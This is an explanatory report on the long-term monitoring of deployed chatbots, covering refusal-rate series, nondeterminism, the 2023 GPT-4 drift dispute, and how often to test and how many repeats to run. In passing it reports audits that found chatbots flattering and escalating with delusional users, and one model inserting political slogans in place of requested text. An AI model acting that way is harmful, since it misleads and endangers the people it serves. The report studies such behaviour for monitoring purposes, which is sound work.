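# Continuity and gaps in the long-term monitoring of deployed AI models

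## What is a continuous record of a model's behaviour, and what is a gap?

Long-term monitoring of a deployed AI model means asking it the same questions at regular intervals after its release and keeping the answers. The models are mostly large language models, programs that write text one small piece at a time. Their makers keep changing them, or the software around them, while the public uses them, and announce only some of the changes. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that researchers cannot learn what a model would have answered last week or last year if nobody asked it the question at the time.

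One complete round of questions is a wave, and successive waves with the same test make a series. Suppose, as an invented example, that a research group sends the same 500 questions to a chatbot every Monday and counts how many it declines to answer. That share is the refusal rate. Ten weeks of it might look like this:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
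| Refusal rate | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% | – | – | – | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The group's server failed in week 5 and nobody noticed until week 8, so the three dashes are a gap. How much the gap matters depends on what the seven recorded numbers measure, which is less obvious than it looks from the chart.

### What sits between the question and the answer

Most people use a model through a chat app on the web or a phone. Programs use an API endpoint, an address at the provider that takes a prompt and returns a named model's answer. Third-party hosts run other developers' models on their own machines, and gateways pass requests to these hosts. One gateway, OpenRouter, gives access to more than 60 providers and 500 models, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Researchers mostly use APIs because they are cheap and easy to automate.

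A model is a set of weights, the numbers fixed by training. A deployed system is the model together with the software around it. When a user types a question into a chat app, the provider's software checks the account and may route the request to one of several models. It adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) and perhaps the user's saved preferences. Filters may screen the question. The model may use tools such as web search while it writes a reply, and more filters may screen the reply. An API request skips some of these steps, and it normally includes no system prompt or tools unless the programmer supplies them.

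Any one layer can change while the others stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues recount that altered system prompts reached users of Grok, the chatbot on X, three times in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts, within seconds of each other, to the chat apps and APIs of seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Over nine tests, the API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, but the difference varied widely. On WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, GPT 5.4 Thinking got 94% right through the API and 75% in the app, while on a test of social bias GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better in the app. Giving the API models approximate copies of the apps' hidden system prompts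 reduced the typical accuracy difference only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The researchers could not confirm that the apps and APIs used the same weights, so part of the difference may come from the model itself.

No fixed correction converts a model's API scores into its app scores. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations in which a simulated user voiced delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and escalation, through the API as in the app. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the app showed more harmful behaviour. The difference can also change over time. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how models handled a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, one version of Grok 4.1 scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In another round the API score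 was still 75, but most of the web answers scored zero.

So the invented chart needs a label showing which route the questions took. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman, a public system that tracks refusals. OpenAI offers no API that returns exactly what a ChatGPT user would see, so they counted a text as refused if either the GPT model declined it or OpenAI's separate moderation filter flagged it. This is a sensible approximation, but it leaves out the app's system prompt and routing. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that audits in general test either the bare model or the finished application and overlook the components in between. A series taken from a chat app can therefore register a change without showing which layer produced it.

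### Why the same question gets different answers

The readings in the chart vary between 1.8% and 2.2%. With 500 questions, one more refusal moves the rate by 0.2 points, which can happen even when nobody has changed anything.

Part of the reason is deliberate. A language model does not pick its next token (a word or piece of a word) outright. It computes a score for every token it knows, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

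$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one with a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. The probability approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero, and at zero the software always takes the top-scoring token.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which in theory should always produce the same one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A provider's hardware processes many users'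 requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are sending requests at the same time.

The differences are tiny, but once one token changes, the text after it diverges too. The company asked an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. That software was slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies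 the number and version of the graphics processors as further causes. It finds the effect especially strong in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

Refusals vary in the same way. Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 100 times to repeat Wikipedia's page on anti-abortion movements. It refused 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular waves. An unchanged system can answer a borderline prompt like this one week and refuse it the next, so one odd reply is weak evidence of a change. Chauvin and colleagues therefore count two endpoints, or one endpoint on two dates, as equivalent only if every prompt has the same distribution of possible answers on both.

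### Audits and series

An audit tests a system from outside with controlled questions. Most audits happen once. Wang and colleagues collected answers between March 6 and May 24, 2026, so their scores describe the systems as they were in those weeks.

A repeated audit runs the same test again later. Kirgis and colleagues tested the endpoint gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared their results with those from another project, SpiralBench, which had used the same opening prompts in mid-August. The endpoint produced roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, and by October the ratio had reversed. Tests on two dates are enough to show a difference that large, but they can't show when the behaviour changed between those dates, or whether it changed in one step or several.

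A continuous series consists of closely spaced rounds of measurement on a fixed schedule, all using the same instrument (the prompts, settings and scoring rules). Every two weeks, AI Watchman asks its models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and each round takes about ten days. Chauvin and colleagues sent a far smaller prompt to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. "Continuous" is relative, since something can always happen between two rounds, even hourly ones. A gap begins when a result that the series needs is missing, so the planned interval between rounds does not count as one.

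The meaning of a record also depends on whether the series follows one named model or a succession of them. In September 2025 Dai and colleagues compared successive releases and found a refusal rate of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. OpenAI had announced that the newer model would refuse less. They also found that GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between August 18 and September 1, 2025, though OpenAI had announced no such change to that model. (The topic has about ten pages, each tried once per wave, so the jump amounts to some four pages.) Someone who tested each model only on its launch day would find the difference between releases but miss the change within GPT-4.1. A series can also follow a product through its successive models. AI Watchman's approximation of ChatGPT does this, switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in August 2025, so a fall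 in the line at that point reflects the new release. Aliases, which are model names that a provider can point at a new version, make it harder to tell whether a series is still following the same model.

### Four forms of gap

A gap is a period, a model or a set of questions for which a series has no usable result, either because no result exists or because the existing results cannot be used.

The simplest kind of gap is a missed wave, as in weeks 5 to 7 of the chart. Even one missed wave can hide a change in behaviour. In the week of September 2, 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate on AI Watchman's abortion pages rose from 0% to 20%, which is two pages out of about ten. Metaxa and Engler report that it was back to its earlier level a week later. If the server had been down for that wave, the series would not show the rise.

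A model may also stop being available. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes how the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a newer model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, in January 2026. The company had posted a notice, but a monitoring program that missed it would have kept recording answers under the old model's name, so the record could look continuous despite the gap.

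Other results are missing because nobody planned to collect them. When Dai and colleagues first asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about Taiwan in February 2025, it refused in Chinese, English, Spanish and French but answered in Russian. Their regular series covers only English and Chinese, so it cannot show whether or when DeepSeek later began refusing in Russian too.

The last form is a break in comparability, where every wave took place but the instrument changed partway. AI Watchman recognises refusals by stock phrases such as "I can't repeat", and GPT-5 worded its refusals so differently that Dai and colleagues had to draw up an almost entirely new list of phrases. Starting on August 15, 2025, they also retried any page that a GPT model declined as too long, using only its first 19,000 characters. In GPT-4.1's first wave, 103 of the 166 refusals had cited length, so a drop in its refusal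 rate after that date could come from the model, the retry or both.

Sometimes a tool used to measure a model's behaviour shuts down. Many studies scored the toxicity of text with Perspective API, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) draws lessons for measurement from its closure, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) links the closure to a wider move towards using language models as moderators. A group that relied on Perspective can still question the same chatbot every week, but it cannot score the new answers as it scored the old ones.

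### What the hole in the chart leaves open

The refusal rate was 2.0% in week 4 and 2.2% in week 8. We can't tell from the chart whether it changed in between. A straight line between the two points makes it look as if nothing happened, but the chatbot could have refused 20% of the questions in week 6 and returned to normal by week 7, or had two such rises. The abortion episode of September 2025 is a reason to take the possibility of such temporary rises seriously.

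Now suppose that the week 8 reading had been 6%. Something would very probably have changed, but it could have happened at any time in the four weeks since the last good reading. The timing can determine how people interpret the change. AI Watchman recorded GPT-5's rise in abortion refusals in its September 2 wave, and the Texas legislature passed a bill on abortion medication on September 3. Dai and colleagues could only speculate about a connection, and if there had been a three-week gap around those dates, they could not have said which came first.

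We also couldn't tell from the 6% reading in week 8 how many times the rate had changed. It may have risen once, from 2% to 6%, and stayed there. Or it may have risen to 15% after one update and fallen to 6% after another, in which case the provider has already reversed part of the first update's effect. Further waves from week 9 onwards would show whether the rate stays at 6%, but not which of these histories occurred.

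## What does repeated measurement show that a single test misses?

A three-week gap is a loss only if the missing waves would have shown something that one careful test could not. Metaxa and Engler argue that they would, because language models are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalized (DEEP).

"Dynamic" means that answers change, partly by chance, partly because of the websites and databases the model consults, and partly because developers adjust models and system prompts, which they don't always disclose. "Ephemeral" means that answers disappear. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, are gone once the user closes the page, and the provider holds any chat history that survives. "Embedded" refers to the filters, tools and hardware around a model. A model that runs on a phone, such as Gemini Nano, is likely to be smaller and less capable than one in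 a data centre. "Personalized" refers to features such as ChatGPT's memory, which lets a user's earlier chats influence later answers. OpenAI introduced it in 2024, and several competitors have copied it.

Not all of these properties favor repeated testing. If answers change and vanish, someone has to save them as they appear, which does favor it. Embedding is a reason to test the product people actually use, but a one-off audit can do that just as well. Personalization complicates both repeated tests and one-off audits. A program that sends questions from a blank account every week records what a user with no history would see, and fewer users fit that description as memory features spread.

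Metaxa and Engler want the record mainly for research on politics and public opinion. They cite a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. A scholar who wants to know whether chatbots influenced a vote needs a record of how the chatbots answered questions during the campaign. The scholar would also need to know who had asked what, which no series of test questions records. Metaxa and Engler compare such a record to the panels social scientists have run for decades, in which the same people are questioned about their work, schooling and family finances. Metaxa co-created AI Watchman, so the article is partly a case for the author's own project.

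### AI Watchman's first summer

Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman's question set from 421 topics. They took 401 from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They searched Wikipedia for about ten pages on each topic, then removed irrelevant pages and duplicates, which left 3,121 pages. They used one fixed revision of each page so later edits could not affect the results, and translated the pages into Chinese with a Microsoft service.

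The prompt is "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a Wikipedia page. Chatbots usually comply, and Wikipedia's tone is neutral, so a refusal is unlikely to be about style. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to recite an encyclopaedia, so the refusal rate doesn't measure how often real users are refused. It is more useful as a sign that something has changed.

In 2025, the chat models were tested fortnightly. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter, was tested weekly and received the page without any instruction. In an August 2026 article, Metaxa and Engler described the whole system as weekly, so either the schedule has tightened or their description is simplified. They also reported that GPT-5's abortion refusals returned to their earlier level after one week, which a strictly fortnightly schedule could not have shown.

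Average refusal rates were 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 2.7% for DeepSeek in Chinese, 2.5% for DeepSeek in English, 2.4% for the moderation endpoint and 1.2% for GPT-5. DeepSeek refused 30.9% of the pages on sensitive Chinese topics, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. A single wave would have been enough to find differences this large.

Later waves showed that refusal rates changed between July and September 2025 in every system except the moderation endpoint. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, with no similar rise in GPT-5 or the moderation endpoint. GPT-5's jump in abortion refusals in the week of September 2 came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and its refusals cited dangerous procedural details and medical dosages. The following week, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion reached 30%.

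These changes would not stand out in an overall average. Two extra refusals among 3,121 pages raise the total rate by 0.06 percentage points. The changes are visible only because AI Watchman reports each topic separately.

A count of refusals can miss a change in how a model responds. By April 2025 DeepSeek had stopped refusing the page on Taiwan, but instead of the requested text it wrote that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman leaves such substitutions out of its refusal rate, so by that measure DeepSeek would have seemed to become more open.

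### The argument over GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) had already made this kind of drift famous. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which then powered ChatGPT. Many readers took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. The mathematics test asked whether a number was prime, and every number in it was, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. They also tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that GPT-4 had mostly guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, without really checking for divisors either time. In the programming test, the June version had added text around its code that stopped the code from running, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

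Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, adding 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 called almost every number composite. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four because it no longer wrote out its reasoning when the prompt told it to. In the programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%, but it rose from 52% to 70% once the researchers stripped out the extra text around the code.

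The two teams chose their composite numbers differently, which probably explains why they disagree about GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and discarded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000. About four in five composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could identify many of these easy ones.

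The programming result reflected a change of format, and the code itself had improved. The prime-number result was a real change in behaviour on that prompt, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4 had lost an ability. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring the ability out. They had also accepted from the start that such changes hurt users, since software that relies on a certain kind of answer can break. Metaxa and Engler still cite the study as evidence of deterioration in both programming and mathematics, although the revised programming result doesn't show deterioration.

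Chen and colleagues also compared the answers one by one, and this part of their work has held up better. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, 27.9% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, but its accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points because corrections nearly offset the new mistakes.

OpenAI was offering both versions through its API at the time, so the researchers could test them side by side without needing any record from March. Such a comparison is possible only while the older version is still available.

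### Daily and weekly series

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) followed 12 models from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They wrote 573 questions, put each in 22 ways, for example by adding "I am a Democrat", and sent most of the resulting 12,000-plus prompts daily. The campaign should not affect the answers to some questions, such as how the electoral process works, but answers to others, such as who would win, could change with the news. Most of the models had no internet access, so news could not reach them and any lasting change in their answers had to have another cause.

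To compare so many free-form answers, the researchers used software that turns a text into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the embedding of one day's answer and $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ is the average for that model and question over the whole study, the distance between them is

$$d = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{u}}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\bar{\mathbf{u}}\rVert}$$

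A distance of zero means the two lists point in the same direction. When a model's answers shift and stay shifted, the daily distances form a step. The method shows when the answers changed, but someone has to read them to find out how they changed.

Cen and colleagues found abrupt changes on September 3, September 24 and October 2. The October change appeared only in GPT-4o and occurred because the researchers were using an alias, which OpenAI moved from the May 2024 snapshot to the August 2024 one. They could not explain the other two. The changes in wording were mild. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined on September 24 to predict how the vote would divide by income. The next day it still declined, but added that lower-income voters might lean Democratic.

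The September 3 step is odd because it appeared in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies could have changed their systems on the same day, but a change in the researchers' own software would produce the same pattern. The study's Perplexity model also switched to a new version that day, so at least one part of the set-up was changing. Another step, in mid-October, affected a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had connected to web search, and it may be an artefact. To save money, they cut off every answer after 128 tokens, and around that date more answers began to hit the limit before they reached the point.

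*Changing Tunes*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, covers a longer period, putting 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers drifted slightly to the right and became more hedged. The shifts often coincided with new versions, so testing each new release would have caught a good part of the drift.

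The largest reversal, in which gpt-5-chat-latest went from mostly harmful to mostly helpful behaviour, comes from a study that tested on only two dates. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o's results through the API stayed roughly the same between those dates. A difference in how the two projects ran the test would probably have affected both models, so it is less likely to explain the reversal. One of the researchers' two endpoints hardly changed in two months, which also counts against their conclusion that safety testing is "practically for naught" because a model can change the next day.

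### Which findings needed a series

| Finding | Measurements needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 refuses less than GPT-4.1 | One wave with both models |
| GPT-4's changes between March and June 2023 | One test of both versions while both were on offer |
| The reversal in gpt-5-chat-latest | Two dates |
| GPT-4.1's rise on Israel | Two dates to see it, fortnightly waves to place it within two weeks |
| GPT-5's brief rise on abortion | At least three closely spaced waves |
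| GPT-4o's change of snapshot in October 2024 | Two dates to see it, daily waves to match it to the update |
| The unexplained steps of September 2024 | Daily waves to show that they were sudden and that several models moved together |
| The rightward drift over 36 weeks | Many waves, to separate a trend from weekly variation |

Testing a model on only two dates is likely to miss a change that soon reverses. Someone who tested GPT-5 on two random days in a year would have about a 4% chance of testing it during any particular week. Two-date studies also depend on luck. Kirgis and colleagues could make their comparison only because SpiralBench had tested the same endpoint in August and kept the results.

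### Noise and coincidence

Many of these changes could be too small to trust. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, complains that studies of drift in deployed models, including those of Chen and Kirgis, do not state how small a change they could detect. Kaplan recommends a null test, in which researchers sample an unchanged model twice and check that the measured difference is zero. Any difference is noise. Chen and colleagues came closest to this. They ran the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on a set of opinion questions, and 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed between runs. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed, well above either figure.

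The problem is harder for AI Watchman because it follows so many topics. If chance alone produced a jump as large as the one on Israel in one topic out of 200, we should expect about two such jumps among its 421 topics between any two waves, and those are the ones people would notice. Dai and colleagues reran some abortion pages 100 times and concluded that refusals probably had risen. But of the pages behind that rise, the one they retested was GPT-4.1's, so the evidence for GPT-5's spike is still two pages in one wave.

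A series does give researchers a way to estimate the noise. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) follows the scores that several chatbots gave in the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026. For one question $x$, it defines the drift over $d$ days as

$$\frac{1}{4|T_d|}\sum_{t,i,j}\left|v(x,t+d,i)-v(x,t,j)\right|$$

Here $v(x,t,j)$ is the score in answer $j$ on day $t$, and $|T_d|$ is the number of pairs of days $d$ days apart. The formula gives the average difference between scores $d$ days apart. If a system doesn't change, this average should be about the same for days 25 apart as for consecutive days.

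For most of the systems, scores on presidential actions differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more when taken 25 days apart than when taken one day apart. The total difference after 25 days was 0.46 to 0.62 points for Gemini and the Claude models, so most of it was already there after one day. Mistral's difference rose from 0.67 points after one day to about 1.0 after 25 days, mostly because its system changed once in the middle of the month. Tests only at the beginning and end of the month could not have distinguished that single change from a gradual one.

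Even a real change may have nothing to do with the week's news. Metaxa and Engler concede that their examples cannot prove a causal link. AI Watchman covers 52 categories of social issue, and at least one is in the headlines almost every week, so it is easy to find an event that coincides with a change. The timing of the abortion refusals is also hard to interpret, because GPT-5's rose just before the Texas vote and soon fell back, while GPT-4.1's peaked several days after it. OpenAI could have applied one policy to each model separately, or made two unrelated updates.

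Closely spaced test dates are still useful because they can rule out explanations. An event cannot have caused a change that came before it, though the expectation of the event might have. Comparisons between topics also help. GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel rose while those on related topics stayed fairly stable, so a general increase in caution probably doesn't explain the rise. To identify the cause, researchers would need evidence from inside the company, such as a dated record of its updates.

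### Pinned models and deeper tests

Many API customers can avoid aliases by requesting a dated snapshot, which should need less frequent testing if it never changes. Much of the drift described above did occur in aliases or coincide with new versions. But Cen and colleagues used dated snapshots of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Sonnet's answers still shifted in both of the unexplained September steps. Anthropic may have changed something around the model, in which case a fixed snapshot did not guarantee fixed behaviour, or the researchers' own software may have caused the steps. In either case, they needed repeated tests to discover the problem.

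A pinned model therefore needs less checking than an alias, but it still needs some. Most users of chat apps can't pin a model. They get whatever the provider is running that day, so they can learn little about later changes to the app from a test of a dated snapshot.

The harder objection to frequent testing is that it costs money, which forces researchers to keep each test shallow. AI Watchman tries each page once per wave. Cen and colleagues left chat apps out of their study, partly because they would have had to create new accounts every day to keep earlier chats from influencing the answers. A fixed list of questions also prevents researchers from following up a strange reply, as testers looking for dangerous behaviour do. Kirgis and colleagues chose a deeper test, in which their assistants carried on 20-turn conversations in the ChatGPT app, pasting in each message by hand and grading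 every reply. They found differences between the app and the API that an automated API series would have missed, but they could hardly have repeated that work every week.

Advocates of monitoring can answer that a missed wave of measurements can't be recovered. A group that postpones a detailed study of chatbots until next year can still do one on next year's systems, but it can't go back and collect last month's answers. Monitoring can also guide detailed studies, as when Dai and colleagues used a routine wave to choose which abortion pages to examine more closely. If the budget allows only one kind of work, the choice depends on the question. A single thorough test is better for finding out whether a new release handles delusional users safely, but it can't show whether a chatbot's answers changed during an election campaign that has already ended.

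## How often must a model be tested, and with how many repeats?

Anyone who monitors a model has to choose how many days to leave between waves and how many times to send each prompt within a wave, and both choices draw on the same budget. In 2025, one pass through AI Watchman's 3,121 pages cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues estimate that running enough repeats to put error bars on their results could multiply the cost by a hundred. A group that can pay for 26 passes a year could test every page once a fortnight. For roughly the same money, it could test each page twice in a monthly wave or six times in a quarterly wave.

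### The interval between waves

Suppose that a chatbot's answers change for $d$ days and then go back to normal, and that waves take place $D$ days apart. If the episode is equally likely to start at any point between two waves, the probability that a wave falls inside it is

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

The chance of catching a seven-day episode is 50% with fortnightly test waves, 23% with monthly waves and 8% with quarterly waves. Weekly waves would always catch it. GPT-5's brief rise in abortion refusals in September 2025 may have lasted about this long.

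A wave can fall inside an episode and still miss it. Suppose a model refuses a certain page 75% of the time during a one-week episode. Fortnightly waves with one attempt per page would have about a 38% chance (0.5 × 0.75) of recording a refusal. Adding a second attempt to each wave raises this only to 47%, but spending the same money on weekly waves raises it to 75%. Frequent waves are therefore a better use of money than repeats for finding short episodes, although one refusal is weak evidence that anything has changed.

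A lasting change is harder to miss because it shows up in every later wave, but the series can only date it to the interval between two waves. Guessing the midpoint of that interval could be wrong by up to a week for fortnightly waves and about six weeks for quarterly ones. AI Watchman's dates are a little less precise still, because the system labels each answer with the day its batch finished, and some answers may be older.

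The frequency of testing matters when two possible causes of a change fall between consecutive tests. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of about 100 everyday tasks, such as naming a bird from a photo, designed to be cheap enough to run daily. A trial run from July 20 to 28, 2026 suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had got worse within days, and on July 29 OpenAI reported that it had changed the model. Daily testing placed the decline before the announcement. If the researchers had tested only on July 20 and August 3, they could not have told whether the decline came before or after the announcement, and any change they had made to their own software on July 30 would have been an equally good explanation.

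### Repeats of one prompt

Dai and colleagues reran pages 100 times each on GPT-4.1, and the results show how reliable a single attempt is. The model refused "History of abortion" every time, "Abortion" 88 times and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page chosen as a control. In the other 12 runs of "Abortion", it failed to repeat the text but did not openly refuse, so AI Watchman's regular count would have missed those runs.

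If a model refuses a prompt with probability $p$, and a researcher sends the prompt $n$ times, the standard error of the measured refusal rate (its typical distance from the true one) is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.75$ and 20 repeats, the standard error is about 0.10, so the measured rate would usually land between 55% and 95%. With 100 repeats it is about 0.04. To halve the error, a researcher needs four times as many repeats. The three schedules that 26 passes can buy look like this:

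| Interval | Attempts per page in each wave | Chance that a wave falls in a seven-day episode | Standard error for a page refused 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1 | 50% | 0.43 |
| One month | 2 | 23% | 0.31 |
| Three months | 6 | 8% | 0.18 |

The reruns also help to show whether GPT-4.1 had changed. No regular wave had recorded a refusal of the page "Anti-abortion movements". If GPT-4.1 had always refused that page 75% of the time, it would have had only a 1.6% chance of answering it in three waves in a row, so a recent rise in its refusal rate is more likely.

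Over the whole summer, GPT-4.1 answered 173 pages (5.55% of the total) in one wave and refused them in another. This figure mixes chance with real changes in the model, and single attempts can't separate the two. DeepSeek was far steadier, with seven inconsistent pages in English and three in Chinese, so repeating its tests would add much less.

GardenBench also makes one attempt per task. In the second half of August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, and they sometimes swapped places between test dates. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues take such swings as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release, but one percentage point is about one task, so two unchanged models could easily swap places too.

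Repeats can differ in wording without differing in substance. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran the same prompts 20 or 30 times on two small models, using "drift" to mean variation between repeated runs, not change over months. At temperature zero, the number of different texts divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, run through an API, and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, run on a local machine. Those figures correspond to about seven and three different texts in 30 runs. Small changes to the prompt's wording raised them to 0.57 and 0.27. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run of both models produced a new text. A monitoring program that checked for any change in the text would therefore raise constant alarms, so it needs to score something more stable, such as whether the model refused.

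### How many repeats are enough?

Metaxa and Engler advise repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, citing their own preliminary research. *The Dice Roll Method* (Žatuchin, 2026) arrives at the same range for a different task, counting the brands that a chatbot recommends. Its simulations compare two versions of a prompt, one of which draws more brand names than the other in about 74% of pairs of answers, excluding ties. With five runs of each version, the main test detects this difference less than a fifth of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 15 to 25 runs, and detecting a medium-sized difference that often takes 30 or more.

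Žatuchin no longer recommends any fixed number, however. The first version of the paper had drawn some of its results from synthetic data by mistake, and the corrected version tells researchers to run a small pilot instead. They should compare how much answers vary between repeats of one prompt with how much they vary between prompts:

$$n = 4 \times \frac{\text{variance between repeats}}{\text{variance between prompts}}$$

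One run of each of 250 different questions was enough to tell the questions apart reliably. For five wordings of one question about gifts, the formula gave 56 runs, but this estimate was too uncertain to establish how many were needed. These results all concern brand recommendations, and Žatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product built on the protocol.

The number of repeats needed to measure refusals also depends on the prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one answer from the small model Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 95% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) covers models that grade other models' answers. On easy questions, one trial matched the majority of 50 trials 90% of the time. Questions on which the grader often gave inconsistent verdicts needed 15 trials to reach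 that level, and on the hardest of them even 50 trials weren't enough to reach 95%. A group could save a lot of money by testing most prompts one to three times and keeping the long runs for borderline ones. But majority verdicts hide some changes, such as a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 60%, because most answers would still be refusals.

### How many answers does a wave need?

A group that wants to detect a change in an overall refusal rate, from $p_1$ to $p_2$, can estimate how many answers it needs in each wave:

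$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real change, at 80%. The group needs about 1,140 independent answers per wave to tell 2% from 4%. With only the 500 questions in the invented chart at the start, it would detect such a doubling about 46% of the time.

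The formula assumes independent answers, and what counts as independent depends on what the group wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed list of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a chatbot always refuses the same ten questions out of 500 and never refuses the others, its refusal rate on that list is exactly 2% in every wave, and one extra refusal is a real change. A series that reuses its questions can therefore detect changes on those questions with fewer answers than the formula requires. But a claim about how the chatbot treats a whole topic also depends on which questions happened to be on the list, and repeating the same questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from that selection.

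Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how little repeats add to a claim of this wider kind. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five. If $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same problem and $R$ is the number of runs, a researcher who counts every run as independent understates the variance by a factor of

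$$1 + (R-1)\rho$$

The typical correlation was 0.74, which makes the factor about 4, so 495 answers gave roughly as much information as 124 independent ones. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. These percentages would be higher at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty. The effect was more extreme in *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in which each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 answers. These were equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent answers, which is close to the number of scenarios in the test.

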